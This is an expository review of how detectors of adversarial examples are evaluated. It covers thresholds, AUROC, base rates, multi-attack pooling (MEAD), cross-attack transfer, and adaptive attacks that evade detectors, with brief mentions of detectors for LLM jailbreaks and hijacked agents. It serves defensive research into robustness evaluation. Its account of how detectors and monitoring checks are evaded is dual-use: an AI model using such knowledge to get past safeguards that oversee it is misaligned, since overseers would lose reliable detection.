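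Clean inputs can also change after deployment. Yun and colleagues found that their thresholds flagged too many clean images when those images changed severely. Recalibrating the thresholds on clean images from the new source brought the FPR back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in all five cases they tested.

The largest differences arise when nobody calibrates the thresholds. *REALIS* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images at the default threshold of 0.5. Three of them flagged less than 1% of real photographs, while another, EFFORT, flagged between 52% and 59%. One of the three, LASTED, had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hardest set of images but caught only 12% of the generated ones, because it scored nearly every image below 0.5. A lower threshold would have helped LASTED a great deal without retraining.

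### Equal AUROC, unequal use

The AUROC avoids the calibration problem because it covers every threshold, but it gives thresholds that nobody would use the same weight as practical ones.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but separate the images differently. Suppose detector A gives 80% of adversarial images higher scores than any clean image, but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Detector B gives 80% of *clean* images lower scores than any adversarial image, but can't distinguish the other 20% from adversarial ones. In both cases, a randomly chosen adversarial image outscores a randomly chosen clean one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so both have an AUROC of 0.9.

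| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 80.2% | 5% |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 81% | 25% |
| FPR at 95% detection | 75% | 19% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 16 times as many attacks as B. But a defender who must catch 95% of attacks would reject three quarters of clean images with A and fewer than a fifth with B. A would suit a website that must avoid annoying its users, while B would suit a system where a missed attack is a disaster and people can recheck the flagged images.

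*Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports the same pattern in real detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a language model's safety training. Some detectors separated a family of attacks from harmless prompts well overall but caught few of those attacks at the low false positive rate chosen for use.

The FPR at 95% detection measures the opposite end of the curve. It favors detectors that work on every kind of attack, because the result depends on the attacks that are hardest to detect. It ignores how few false positives a detector needs to catch the easy ones. In Granese and colleagues' tests, it ranks the detectors differently from the AUROC on both datasets.

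| Dataset | Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing | 0.664 | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 0.646 | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.640 | 81.8% |
| MNIST | MagNet | 0.934 | 29.8% |
| MNIST | NSS | 0.907 | 29.3% |

On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing has a better AUROC than MagNet but a worse FPR. MagNet and LID have almost the same AUROC, but their FPRs differ by 12 percentage points. Neither metric helps much in deciding which detector to install, because a system that rejects 70% of clean images is useless, and the detectors could compare quite differently at an FPR of 1% or 5%.

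A threshold chosen to catch a given share of attacks can also miss that target. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) sets thresholds to catch 80% of attacks on AI agents, but one detector, a small recurrent neural network, caught only 68.2% in the test. Calibrating such a threshold also requires examples of attacks, which a defender may not have.

The detection rate at a fixed FPR is closer to what a defender needs, if the defender can tolerate that FPR. It is also less stable, since a handful of high-scoring clean inputs can determine the threshold. In one experiment in *Beyond AUROC*, the detection rate for one family of jailbreaks varied between 0% and 100% across random draws of the setup, while the overall AUROC barely changed. Redrawing only the detector's reference examples was enough to change the detection rate. A single detection rate at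 1% FPR can therefore depend heavily on chance, and it doesn't show how much the rate would fall at 0.5% FPR.

Researchers who attack detectors often report the attack's success rate instead. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, define SR@N as the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape the detector when the detector's FPR is N%. They report SR@5, because 5% is common in the literature, and SR@50 as an extreme case, since a detector with that FPR rejects half of all clean images.

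SR@N is a good measure of the whole system, but it doesn't separate the detector's contribution from the classifier's. As Bryniarski and colleagues point out, an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of images fool the classifier and the detector catches none, or that all of them fool the classifier and the detector catches 6%. The classifier's contribution can be very large. Yun and colleagues attacked their detector and its classifier together and counted the images that the system either flagged or labeled correctly. At an FPR of 5%, the share was 21% to 23% with an ordinary classifier and over 93% with one trained on adversarial examples, so the second result alone could make the detector look excellent.

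The choice of metric still matters when a single score combines detection with false alarms. *REALIS* ranks EFFORT second by F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, even though EFFORT flags 59% of the real photographs in the hardest set. The rankings by F1 and AUROC correlate at only 0.35.

### One attack per 1,000 inputs

Most experiments use similar numbers of clean and adversarial images. Attacks on a deployed system may be rare, in which case most alarms will be false even at a modest FPR. Suppose a service receives a million images, 1,000 of them adversarial, and the detectors perform as they did on average in the CIFAR-10 test.

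| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 787 | 100,699 | 128 |
| SFAD | 517 | 108,891 | 211 |
| KD+BU | 463 | 39,361 | 85 |
| MagNet | 101 | 7,692 | 76 |

NIC catches by far the most attacks, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. MagNet has the best ratio of genuine to false alarms but misses 899 attacks. A detector that caught 90% of attacks would need an FPR of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be genuine. That would be nine false alarms on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which is too few to measure the rate precisely.

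*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports the same effect for a detector with a fairly good AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of inputs, only 7.6% of its alarms were for real attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of inputs, that share would fall to 0.4%. The mix of harmless inputs affected the share as much as the rarity of attacks did, so a detector will look too precise if the harmless inputs in its test set are easier to classify than those in real traffic.

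Yun and colleagues provide a formula for whether a detector is worth having. If a share p of inputs is adversarial,

overall accuracy = (1 − p) · C + p · R,

where C is the share of clean inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, and R is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags or labels correctly. Take a classifier that is right on 95% of clean images and wrong on every adversarial one. Add a detector that catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, with false alarms spread evenly over the clean images. C falls from 95% to 90.25%, and R rises from 0 to 90%. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, overall accuracy *drops* from 94.9% to 90.2%. The detector raises it only if attacks make up more than about 5% of inputs.

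This counts a needless rejection and a successful attack as equally bad. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the detector is worth using when an attack that gets through does more than about 53 times as much harm as rejecting a good image. That may well be true for a self-driving car recognizing a stop sign, but it probably isn't for a photo album.

### What counts as a success

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, and 30 of them fool the classifier. The detector flags 24 of those 30, and 14 of the 70 that the classifier still labels correctly. There are at least three ways to report this:

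- 80%, if the experimenter drops the failed attacks (24 of 30)
- 38%, if every altered image counts as one to detect (38 of 100)
- 94%, if an image counts as handled whenever the system flags it or labels it correctly (24 + 70 of 100)

Aldahdooh et al. and Granese et al. both drop failed attacks, so their detection rates are of the first kind. This is sensible, but it means that different attacks are scored on different images. In Granese et al.'s combined test, an image counts as detected only if the detector catches every successful attack on it. Some detectors scored better on this test than on a single kind of attack, even though it should be harder. This can happen because an image on which one of four attacks fails is dropped from the test for that attack but stays in the combined test, where it counts as a success if the detector catches the other three.

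MagNet's results depend heavily on the third way of counting. Meng and Chen count an adversarial example as handled correctly if the system either flags it or labels it correctly, possibly with the help of the repair step. On MNIST, the system was more than 99% accurate on nine of the ten attacks they tried. The review's test used other attacks and only the detector, and its average result was 78.69%.

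The lower figure understates what MagNet can do, because its detector is meant to reject images far from the clean data and leave closer ones to the repair step. In describing its setup, the review also mentions only reconstruction error, not MagNet's comparison of predictions. The 10.11% average on CIFAR-10 may therefore describe only the part of MagNet least suited to those attacks.

Bryniarski and colleagues measure SR@N with targeted attacks, so an image that evades the detector but gets a wrong label other than the attacker's target counts as a failed attack, even though the defense has failed too. They chose targeted attacks because these are harder, and a defense that fails against them will also fail against untargeted ones. But a defense can withstand targeted attacks and still fail against untargeted ones, so a low SR@N for targeted attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

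The usual false positive rate (FPR) counts every rejected clean image as an error, even if the classifier would have mislabeled it. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier mislabels over a third of clean images, so it would probably have mislabeled some of the 16.38% that SFAD rejected. Yun and colleagues' formula doesn't penalize such rejections, because C counts only clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

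## How much does a detection rate depend on the attack used to measure it?

Changing only the attack can move a detection rate from almost zero to 100%. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet detected 3.11% of FGSM images at a perturbation budget of 16 (on a 0–255 scale) and 100% at 32. Feature squeezing's detection rate on BIM images fell from 8.74% at a budget of 8 to 0.34% at 16.

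### Why a stronger attack can be easier or harder to catch

A larger perturbation budget lets an attack change the pixels more, which tends to make the attack easier to detect. It may also let the attack make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which tends to make detection harder.

| Attack and budget | MagNet | Feature squeezing | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 | 0.72% | 29.33% | 67.94% |
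| FGSM, 16 | 3.11% | 35.34% | 79.90% |
| FGSM, 32 | 100% | 32.83% | 92.58% |
| BIM, 8 | 0.56% | 8.74% | 18.12% |
| BIM, 16 | 0.69% | 0.34% | 45.35% |

MagNet flags an image when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, and that error grows with the change to the pixels. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so perturbations are about the same size across all the images in a test. Their errors probably cross the threshold at nearly the same budget, which would explain why the detection rate jumps instead of climbing gradually.

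Feature squeezing checks whether the model's prediction changes when the image loses detail. With a larger budget, BIM moves the image deeper into the wrong class, where squeezing rarely changes the label. At a budget of 16, the detection rate is far below the false positive rate of 5.07%, so squeezing changes the predictions for these adversarial images less than those for clean ones. FGSM takes only one step, in a direction computed at the clean image, and a longer step in that direction doesn't reliably lead deeper into the wrong class. Feature squeezing therefore catches about a third of FGSM images at every budget.

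SFAD seems to show both effects. Its detection rate for PGD with an L1 limit fell from 66.06% at a budget of 5 to 13.7% at 15, but its rate for L∞ PGD rose from 29.49% at a budget of 8 to 52.9% at 16. An L1 budget of 15, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about one brightness level, so a larger budget in that range may increase confidence without adding much visible noise.

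The same detector can do better in one test and worse in another as the attack budget grows. Granese and colleagues also tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 against L1 PGD, and its AUROC rose from 0.765 at a budget of 5 to 0.936 at 15 and 0.990 at 40. In the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, its detection rate fell from 75.61% to 56.61% between budgets of 5 and 15. The different metrics are unlikely to explain opposite trends. The victim classifiers also differed. One test used a small convolutional network and the other used a ResNet-18, which is much deeper. A claim that feature squeezing fails against strong attacks therefore needs to name the classifier as well as the attack.

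### Several attacks on every image

Granese and colleagues argue that testing with a single attack makes detectors look too good and biases comparisons between them. Their MEAD framework runs a whole group of attacks on each clean image, all with the same norm and budget, and discards the altered images that fail to fool the classifier. For a clean image x, let S(x) be the set of attacks that succeed. At a given threshold, the image and its altered versions count as follows:

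- a true positive if the detector flags the result of every attack in S(x)
- a false negative if it misses at least one of them
- a true negative if it does not flag x itself
- a false positive if it flags x

(The printed formula for a true positive reads as if every attack in the group had to fool the classifier, but the explanation around it makes clear that failed attacks drop out.)

In effect, the lowest score among the successful attacks becomes the score for the image. If a detector scores three adversarial versions of an image at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, the image counts as missed.

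The attacks in a group differ in their algorithm and in their objective, which is the quantity that the attack tries to increase. Let q be the class probabilities for the clean image, q′ those for the altered one, and y the true label. MEAD uses four objectives:

- cross-entropy, the usual choice: −log q′_y
- KL divergence: Σ q_c log(q_c / q′_c)
- Fisher–Rao distance: 2 arccos(Σ √(q_c q′_c))
- Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σ q′_c²)

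Raising the cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true label. KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far the new prediction is from the original one. Gini impurity is highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, it is 0 for probabilities of (1, 0) and 0.29 for (0.5, 0.5), so an attack that maximizes it moves the input to the boundary between the classes and keeps it there.

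Granese and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial data. They drew 300 points from each of two round Gaussian clouds, centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 1, and trained a small network to separate them. They then attacked the network with PGD, using either cross-entropy or Gini impurity, and chose budgets that reduced its accuracy to 50% in both cases. The cross-entropy attack moved points into the other class's region, while the Gini impurity attack moved them to where the network was least certain.

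A detector trained on the cross-entropy points was 71% accurate on a mix of clean and cross-entropy points, but 62% accurate when Gini points replaced the cross-entropy ones. A detector trained on Gini points dropped from 87% to 63% in the reverse test. The test set was small enough that chance could explain part of the drop of nine percentage points, but the drop of 24 percentage points is harder to attribute to chance.

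### What pooling does to the scores

On CIFAR-10, Granese and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and averaged the AUROC over seven L1 budgets.

| Detector | Cross-entropy only | Gini only | All four objectives pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.928 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| KD+BU | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.509 |
| LID | 0.696 | 0.889 | 0.508 |
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| MagNet | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.496 |

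KL divergence and Fisher–Rao distance are missing from the table because their results are within 0.01 of those for cross-entropy.

Feature squeezing's AUROC falls from 0.928 under the usual objective to 0.754 under MEAD, and its FPR at 95% detection rises from 25.1% to 64.8%. The Gini impurity objective alone lowers the AUROC to 0.735, so pooling attacks doesn't explain the drop. The detector probably does worse because this objective favors undecided predictions, which squeezing can change less. If squeezing moves the probabilities from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the score is 2. If it moves them from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), the score is 1, which is below the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

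LID and KD+BU have pooled scores far below their scores for any single objective, even though three of the four objectives are almost interchangeable. Both detectors use randomness, LID in its choice of comparison images and KD+BU in its dropout. If a detector's score for an image varies from run to run, the lowest of several scores will often be low by luck. The other three detectors have no such randomness, and their pooled scores are little or no lower than their scores for their worst single objective. Scoring the same adversarial image several times would show how much of the drop for LID and KD+BU is noise.

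Pooling also lowers the AUROC of a random detector. If n attacks succeed on each image and a detector gives every image an independent random score, the clean image has a 1/(n + 1) chance of getting the lowest score, so the AUROC is 1/(n + 1) instead of 0.5. That is 0.2 for four attacks and 0.07 for 13. Granese and colleagues write that KD+BU is worse than a random detector in most settings, which is too harsh if they were comparing it with 0.5.

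### Which attacks are in the pool

A pooled score depends heavily on which attacks are in the group. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) lists the attacks in each group. Every L∞ group on CIFAR-10 contains FGSM, BIM and PGD, each with all four objectives, for a total of 12 attacks, and two of the groups have one more attack each.

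| L∞ budget (scale 0 to 1) | Extra attack | NSS | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | none | 0.830 | 0.586 |
| 0.0625 | none | 0.960 | 0.746 |
| 0.125 | Square Attack | 0.094 | 0.870 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| 0.3125 | CW | 0.632 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.825 | 0.980 |

NSS's low score at a budget of 0.125 is almost certainly due to Square Attack rather than the size of the budget, because NSS caught only 1.49% of Square Attack images in the CIFAR-10 tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues. MagNet's drop at 0.3125 is also due to the attack used, which was CW. CW searches for the smallest change that works, so a larger budget doesn't make its perturbations large enough for MagNet to detect.

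As a remedy, the minimax paper proposes combining four small detectors, each trained on PGD examples with a different objective. For each input, the method weights their outputs to limit the worst-case loss relative to whichever detector is right. The combination has an AUROC of 0.889 at a budget of 0.125, almost 0.8 above NSS, but that lead is mostly due to Square Attack. NSS is ahead at budgets of 0.0625 and 0.25. The combined detector had also trained on all four objectives used in the test, whereas NSS had trained on a single PGD setting.

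The overall MEAD averages also depend on how attacks are grouped. They give equal weight to the L1, L2 and L∞ groups and to a fourth group containing only the spatial attack. The spatial attack therefore makes up a quarter of the average, although it fooled the classifier on only 24% of images. NSS has the best overall AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 0.718, compared with 0.664 for feature squeezing. Without the spatial attack, feature squeezing would lead by 0.677 to 0.663.

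Weak attacks can have the same outsized influence within a group. On MNIST, L2 PGD with budgets up to 0.3125 fooled the classifier on about 1% of images. Yet each of those budgets counts as much in the L2 average as a budget of 2, at which 63% of the cross-entropy attacks succeeded.

Failed attacks also explain why feature squeezing scores slightly better against the pool than against the Gini impurity attack alone. At the largest L1 budget, the Gini attack fooled the classifier on 70% of images and the cross-entropy attack on 95%, so the pool includes many images on which the Gini attack failed.

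Whether MEAD's all-or-nothing rule is fair depends on what happens after an alarm. The rule is fair if an attacker can keep trying different attacks without penalty, because the detector then only has to miss one. But if a service blocks a client at the first alarm, a detector that catches 12 attacks out of 13 will usually stop the attacker. MEAD also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, as Granese and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knew about the detector could design a more damaging attack, so MEAD doesn't measure the worst case.

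### Known attacks, mixtures and unseen attacks

The supervised detectors in MEAD had a further disadvantage. Granese and colleagues trained them only on L∞ PGD with a budget of 0.03125 and then tested them on everything else, which they give as the reason for results much worse than in the original papers. There are three common ways to test a supervised detector:

- In a single-attack test, the detector trains on one attack and is tested on new images altered by the same attack.
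- In a mixed-attack test, one detector trains on examples of all the attacks, and the experimenters report its results for each.
- In a cross-attack test, the detector is tested on attacks that were not in its training data.

Only the cross-attack test shows much about how a detector would perform against an attacker who is free to choose a new method. A mixed-attack test is still useful if attackers mostly rely on published tools, but training on a mix can trade accuracy on one attack for accuracy on another. In the two-cloud experiment, a detector trained on both kinds of points was 79.8% accurate on Gini points and 66.3% on cross-entropy points. On each kind, it did better than a detector trained only on the other kind but worse than one trained only on that kind.

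An attack's name is a poor guide to whether it is new to a detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the NSS detector only on L∞ PGD, with budgets from 0.03125 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, it then caught 99.94% of FGSM images at a budget of 16, but only 5.32% of PGD images with an L1 budget of 5, which is below its false positive rate of 6.56%. FGSM and L∞ PGD both spread noise over the whole image, whereas the L1 budget, if spread evenly, would change each value by less than half a brightness level.

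It is therefore risky to judge generalization from one choice of training and test attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a more thorough design that pairs training and test attacks drawn from FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Testing each pair in both directions can show whether a detector trained on one attack detects another but not the reverse. The paper counts 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ, but four attacks give only 12. The other four are presumably tests on its hybrid set, and if that set mixes all four attacks, each of those tests includes the training attack.

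A cross-attack test should also include detectors that don't train on attacks. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, the new detector trained on a fast gradient attack and PGD, then caught 98% to 100% of images from four other attacks. Feature squeezing caught 89% to 99% of images from the same four attacks without training on any. The reported accuracies imply that feature squeezing had a false positive rate of 10% in every test, while the new detector's varied between 5% and 11%. A fixed detector should flag the same clean images whichever attack it faces, so something besides the attack seems to have changed between the tests.

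### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida et al., 2026) reports all three kinds of test for one detector. The detector records the classifier's computation as a graph whose nodes are strongly activated parts of the network and whose edges are the connections between them. A second neural network learns to distinguish the graphs of clean images from those of adversarial ones. The attacked classifier is a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The tests use three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD from AutoAttack) and three black-box attacks (SPSA, Square Attack and SIT).

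| Training | Testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attack | The same attack | 96.75% to 99.00% |
| All six attacks | Each attack | 99.75% to 100% |
| White-box attacks | Each black-box attack | 98.33% |
| Black-box attacks | Each white-box attack | 96.67% to 100% |

The mixed-attack results are the best, but Ben Hmida and colleagues warn that they don't measure performance on unseen attacks. The results suggest that the detector can learn several attacks at once without the compromise seen in the two-cloud experiment, though it may simply have benefited from more training data.

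The cross-attack results are almost as high, but they rest on very few images. Every accuracy and detection rate is consistent with a test on 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, whereas the single-attack tests used 400 images each. An accuracy of 98.33% would then mean one error in 60, and a detector with a true detection rate of 90% would catch all 30 adversarial images about 4% of the time. With so few images, it is unsurprising that the detector scored 100% on FGSM after training on other attacks but 96.75% after training on FGSM.

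The perturbations could also be very large, with an L∞ budget of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe this as a stress test, but it may make detection easier. MagNet caught every FGSM image at less than half that budget, without training on any attack. A detector that had only learned to recognize heavy noise would also transfer well between attacks that all add it. Repeating the cross-attack tests at 8/255, with a few hundred images per attack, would be a much better check.

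CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, detected 90.09% of PGD images, while NeuroTrace detected 99.75%. But NeuroTrace's figure matches its accuracy after training on all six attacks, whereas CIGA fits one-class classifiers to clean images. The gap may therefore reflect the detectors' training data as much as the quality of their graphs.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested transfer with smaller perturbations and more combinations. The classifiers under attack are versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP classifies an image by finding the best match among prompts such as "a photo of a ship". The detector compares the image with 70 other prompts, on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It computes 43 numbers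 that summarize the matches, including how much they change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three datasets and three versions of the model. They first trained a separate detector for each attack, and the AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. They then trained detectors only on PGD and tested them on four other attacks, where the AUROC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. The ranges are nearly the same, but the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and model was clearly lower for the detectors trained only on PGD.

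| Test attack | Detector trained on that attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

Flow, which warps the image instead of adding noise, is the easiest attack to detect when the detector has trained on it and the hardest when it hasn't. The detection rate for AutoAttack, which includes versions of PGD, drops the least without that training. MI-FGSM is also similar to PGD, since it adds momentum to the same kind of iterative step. The tests on Flow and CW are therefore better evidence of how well detectors handle attacks that are really new.

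Over all four attacks, the average AUROC falls from 0.985 to 0.948, which means the detector ranks a clean image above an adversarial one more than three times as often. The detection rate at a practical threshold could fall by more. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report detection rates for the cross-attack tests, but they do for full and simplified versions of the detector trained and tested on PGD. The full version had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 92.85% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. A simplified version with an AUROC of 0.947, about the cross-attack average, caught 74.10%. If the cross-attack ROC curves have shapes similar to these, an unseen attack would be roughly three and a half times as likely to get through as a familiar one.

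## What changes when the attacker knows about the detector?

Detection rates usually fall sharply when the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained six detectors on each of three datasets. Against PGD attacks aimed only at the classifier, every detector had an AUROC of 1.00. Against two attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.13 and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, and almost 0 on SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. An AUROC of 0 means every adversarial image got a less suspicious score than every clean one.

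Aldahdooh et al. and the MEAD tests used only attackers who didn't know about the detector, so their results measure how well a detector catches attacks that aren't designed to evade it.

### Ten detectors tested again

The best-known measurement of this gap is Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test of ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Six of the ten were significantly less effective than believed even against the zero-knowledge adversary. Against the perfect-knowledge adversary, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

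For the zero-knowledge adversary, Carlini and Wagner used the CW attack without adapting it to the detector. This attack is stronger than those used in many of the original tests.

| Detector | Detection rate, weaker attacks | Detection rate, CW attack |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | 99% (CIFAR-10) | 81% at 28% FPR (CIFAR-10) |
| PCA on hidden layers, first stage | 80% at 0% FPR (ImageNet) | 62% at 37% FPR (MNIST), 56% at 40% FPR (CIFAR-10) |
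| Dropout uncertainty | 96% at under 1% FPR (MNIST) | 75% (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) |

The second row overstates the effect of the attack, because the dataset changed too. Carlini and Wagner also had trouble training Metzen's detector and report results for the best version they could get, so its designers might have done better. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so some of the poor results could be due to imperfect reimplementations.

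Other results are harder to attribute to the copying. On CIFAR-10, the CW image had a higher kernel density than its clean original 80% of the time, although kernel density detection relies on adversarial images having low density. Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse with BIM and a different classifier.

A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis to find unusual patterns in the pixels. Carlini and Wagner traced its success on MNIST to the image borders, which are almost always black in that dataset but slightly lighter after a typical attack. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

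When the attacker knows about the detector, Carlini and Wagner mostly report the average L2 distance from the original image to the nearest image that gets past the defense. This distance should grow if the detector helps.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance without detector | Distance with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
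| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

A percentage increase in the size of the changes an attacker must make can be misleading by itself. Metzen's detector forces attackers to make changes a third larger, but people still can't see them. On MNIST, the changes needed to get past kernel density are barely visible. Dropout uncertainty raised the required distance between original and altered CIFAR-10 images to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner put at about five times the baseline. They call it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they did not completely break, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

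The increase in distance also depends on the baseline. One of the ten methods, by Bhagoji and colleagues, keeps only the main components of an image before classifying it. Against its best version, an attacker needed changes nearly three times as large as against the same network using all the components. But that network was simple, and almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defense was harder to fool than the protected version.

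### Two detectors that caught 98%

Results for a single method can differ widely, as they do for the detectors by Grosse and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues. Grosse's detector adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier and retrains it, while Gong's is a separate network.

Carlini and Wagner trained Grosse's and Gong's detectors on CW adversarial images from MNIST and tested them on new ones. Anyone who reported only this test could have claimed an almost perfect defense. Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of the images, and the classifier labeled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% both evaded the detector and fooled the classifier. Gong's detector caught 98%.

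On CIFAR-10, these same two detectors needed a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks, even though the attacker was unaware of them. Neither design came with a claim of robustness on CIFAR-10, so this result limits where the 98% applies rather than being a failed replication.

The 98% detection rate on MNIST also did not hold against the informed attacker. The attack succeeded every time against both detectors, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than on the unprotected classifier. On CIFAR-10, the changes were less than 5% larger.

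Keeping the trained detector secret made little difference. In the limited-knowledge test of Grosse's method, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same as without a detector, and the detector raised the average distance by only 4%, from 5.1 to 5.3. Both distances are more than twice those in the perfect-knowledge test because the attacker didn't have the exact model. Gong's results were the same.

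One detector can have a detection rate of 98% or zero on the same digits, depending on what the attacker knows. Both rates are correct, because the first measures how well the detector catches attacks already in circulation and the second shows what a determined attacker can do.

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues retested four later detectors from leading conferences against attackers who knew about the detectors. All four did worse than random guessing, while the classifiers they protected got every image wrong.

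### Why a weak adaptive test can leave a high score standing

A detector's score can be unrealistically high even when the attacker knows about the detector. The attacker searches for images that fool both the classifier and the detector. Finding one shows that the detector has a weakness, but finding none could mean either that no such images exist or that the search was poor, and the detection rate looks the same in both cases. The measured rate is therefore an upper limit on what the detector would achieve against the best possible attack.

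When Carlini and Wagner first ran an informed attack against dropout uncertainty, the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. After investigating, they concluded that the attack was badly suited to this detector and designed another, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could truthfully have written that the detector caught 60% of attacks under an adaptive test.

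When an attack on a new defense fails, the defense's designers have less reason than an attacker to try another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reexamined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, including some detectors. Almost all of the original papers had used adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen defenses did substantially worse under better ones. The new attacks relied on well-known tools and were usually simpler than the originals. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without working out how their own defense differed.

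This is why the presence of an adaptive test is, by itself, a poor guide to quality. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Four years later, Lapid and colleagues still complain that most detectors are tested only against attackers who know nothing about them. Both may be right, since Tramèr and colleagues describe defenses in general, not just detectors.

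*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack more strictly, as one constructed after the defense is completely specified. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to a machine learning test set, which loses its value if researchers keep adjusting their model to it.

A high detection rate can also come from a badly set threshold. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a detector that measures distance from the average of each class and appeared to catch 100% of informed attacks. Its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit the detector. On new clean images, its false positive rate was 77%, so it flagged most images whether or not they had been attacked. The paper's adversarial images are unusual, with an L2 distance of about 12 on CIFAR-10, but the same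 error could happen with any kind. With thresholds set properly, none of the feature-distance detectors in the paper withstood an informed attacker.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say they believe that a large part of the reason most published defenses soon turn out not to work is that it is hard to test a defense against an attacker who knows about it. It therefore matters who ran the test, because a detector's designers may take a failed attack as a sign that the detector works, while people who want to break it will keep trying.

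### Are tests with unaware attackers worth anything?

One view is that detection rates measured against attackers who don't know about the detector are weak evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner treat this zero-knowledge adversary as the weakest threat and think any serious defense should withstand it easily. A detector's description is usually public, and attackers who learn of it can change their methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* likewise argues that a defense should withstand future attacks within its stated threat model, not only existing ones.

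A test using attacks that don't target the detector is still useful when the detector fails it. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses adversarial images made against a group of other detectors, never the one under test. It argues that a detector that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable in practice, because real attackers may have stronger attacks aimed specifically at it. This seems right, and it can save the effort of building an elaborate attack. For example, one detector's 40% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was enough to show that it wasn't ready for that dataset.

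The other view is that many attackers don't know about the detector. Some run published tools against whatever system they find, and a detector that catches them is useful even if an expert could get past it. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024), which combines several detectors, argues that an attacker can fool the combination only with complete access to every detector in it, and must keep up as the defender adds new ones.

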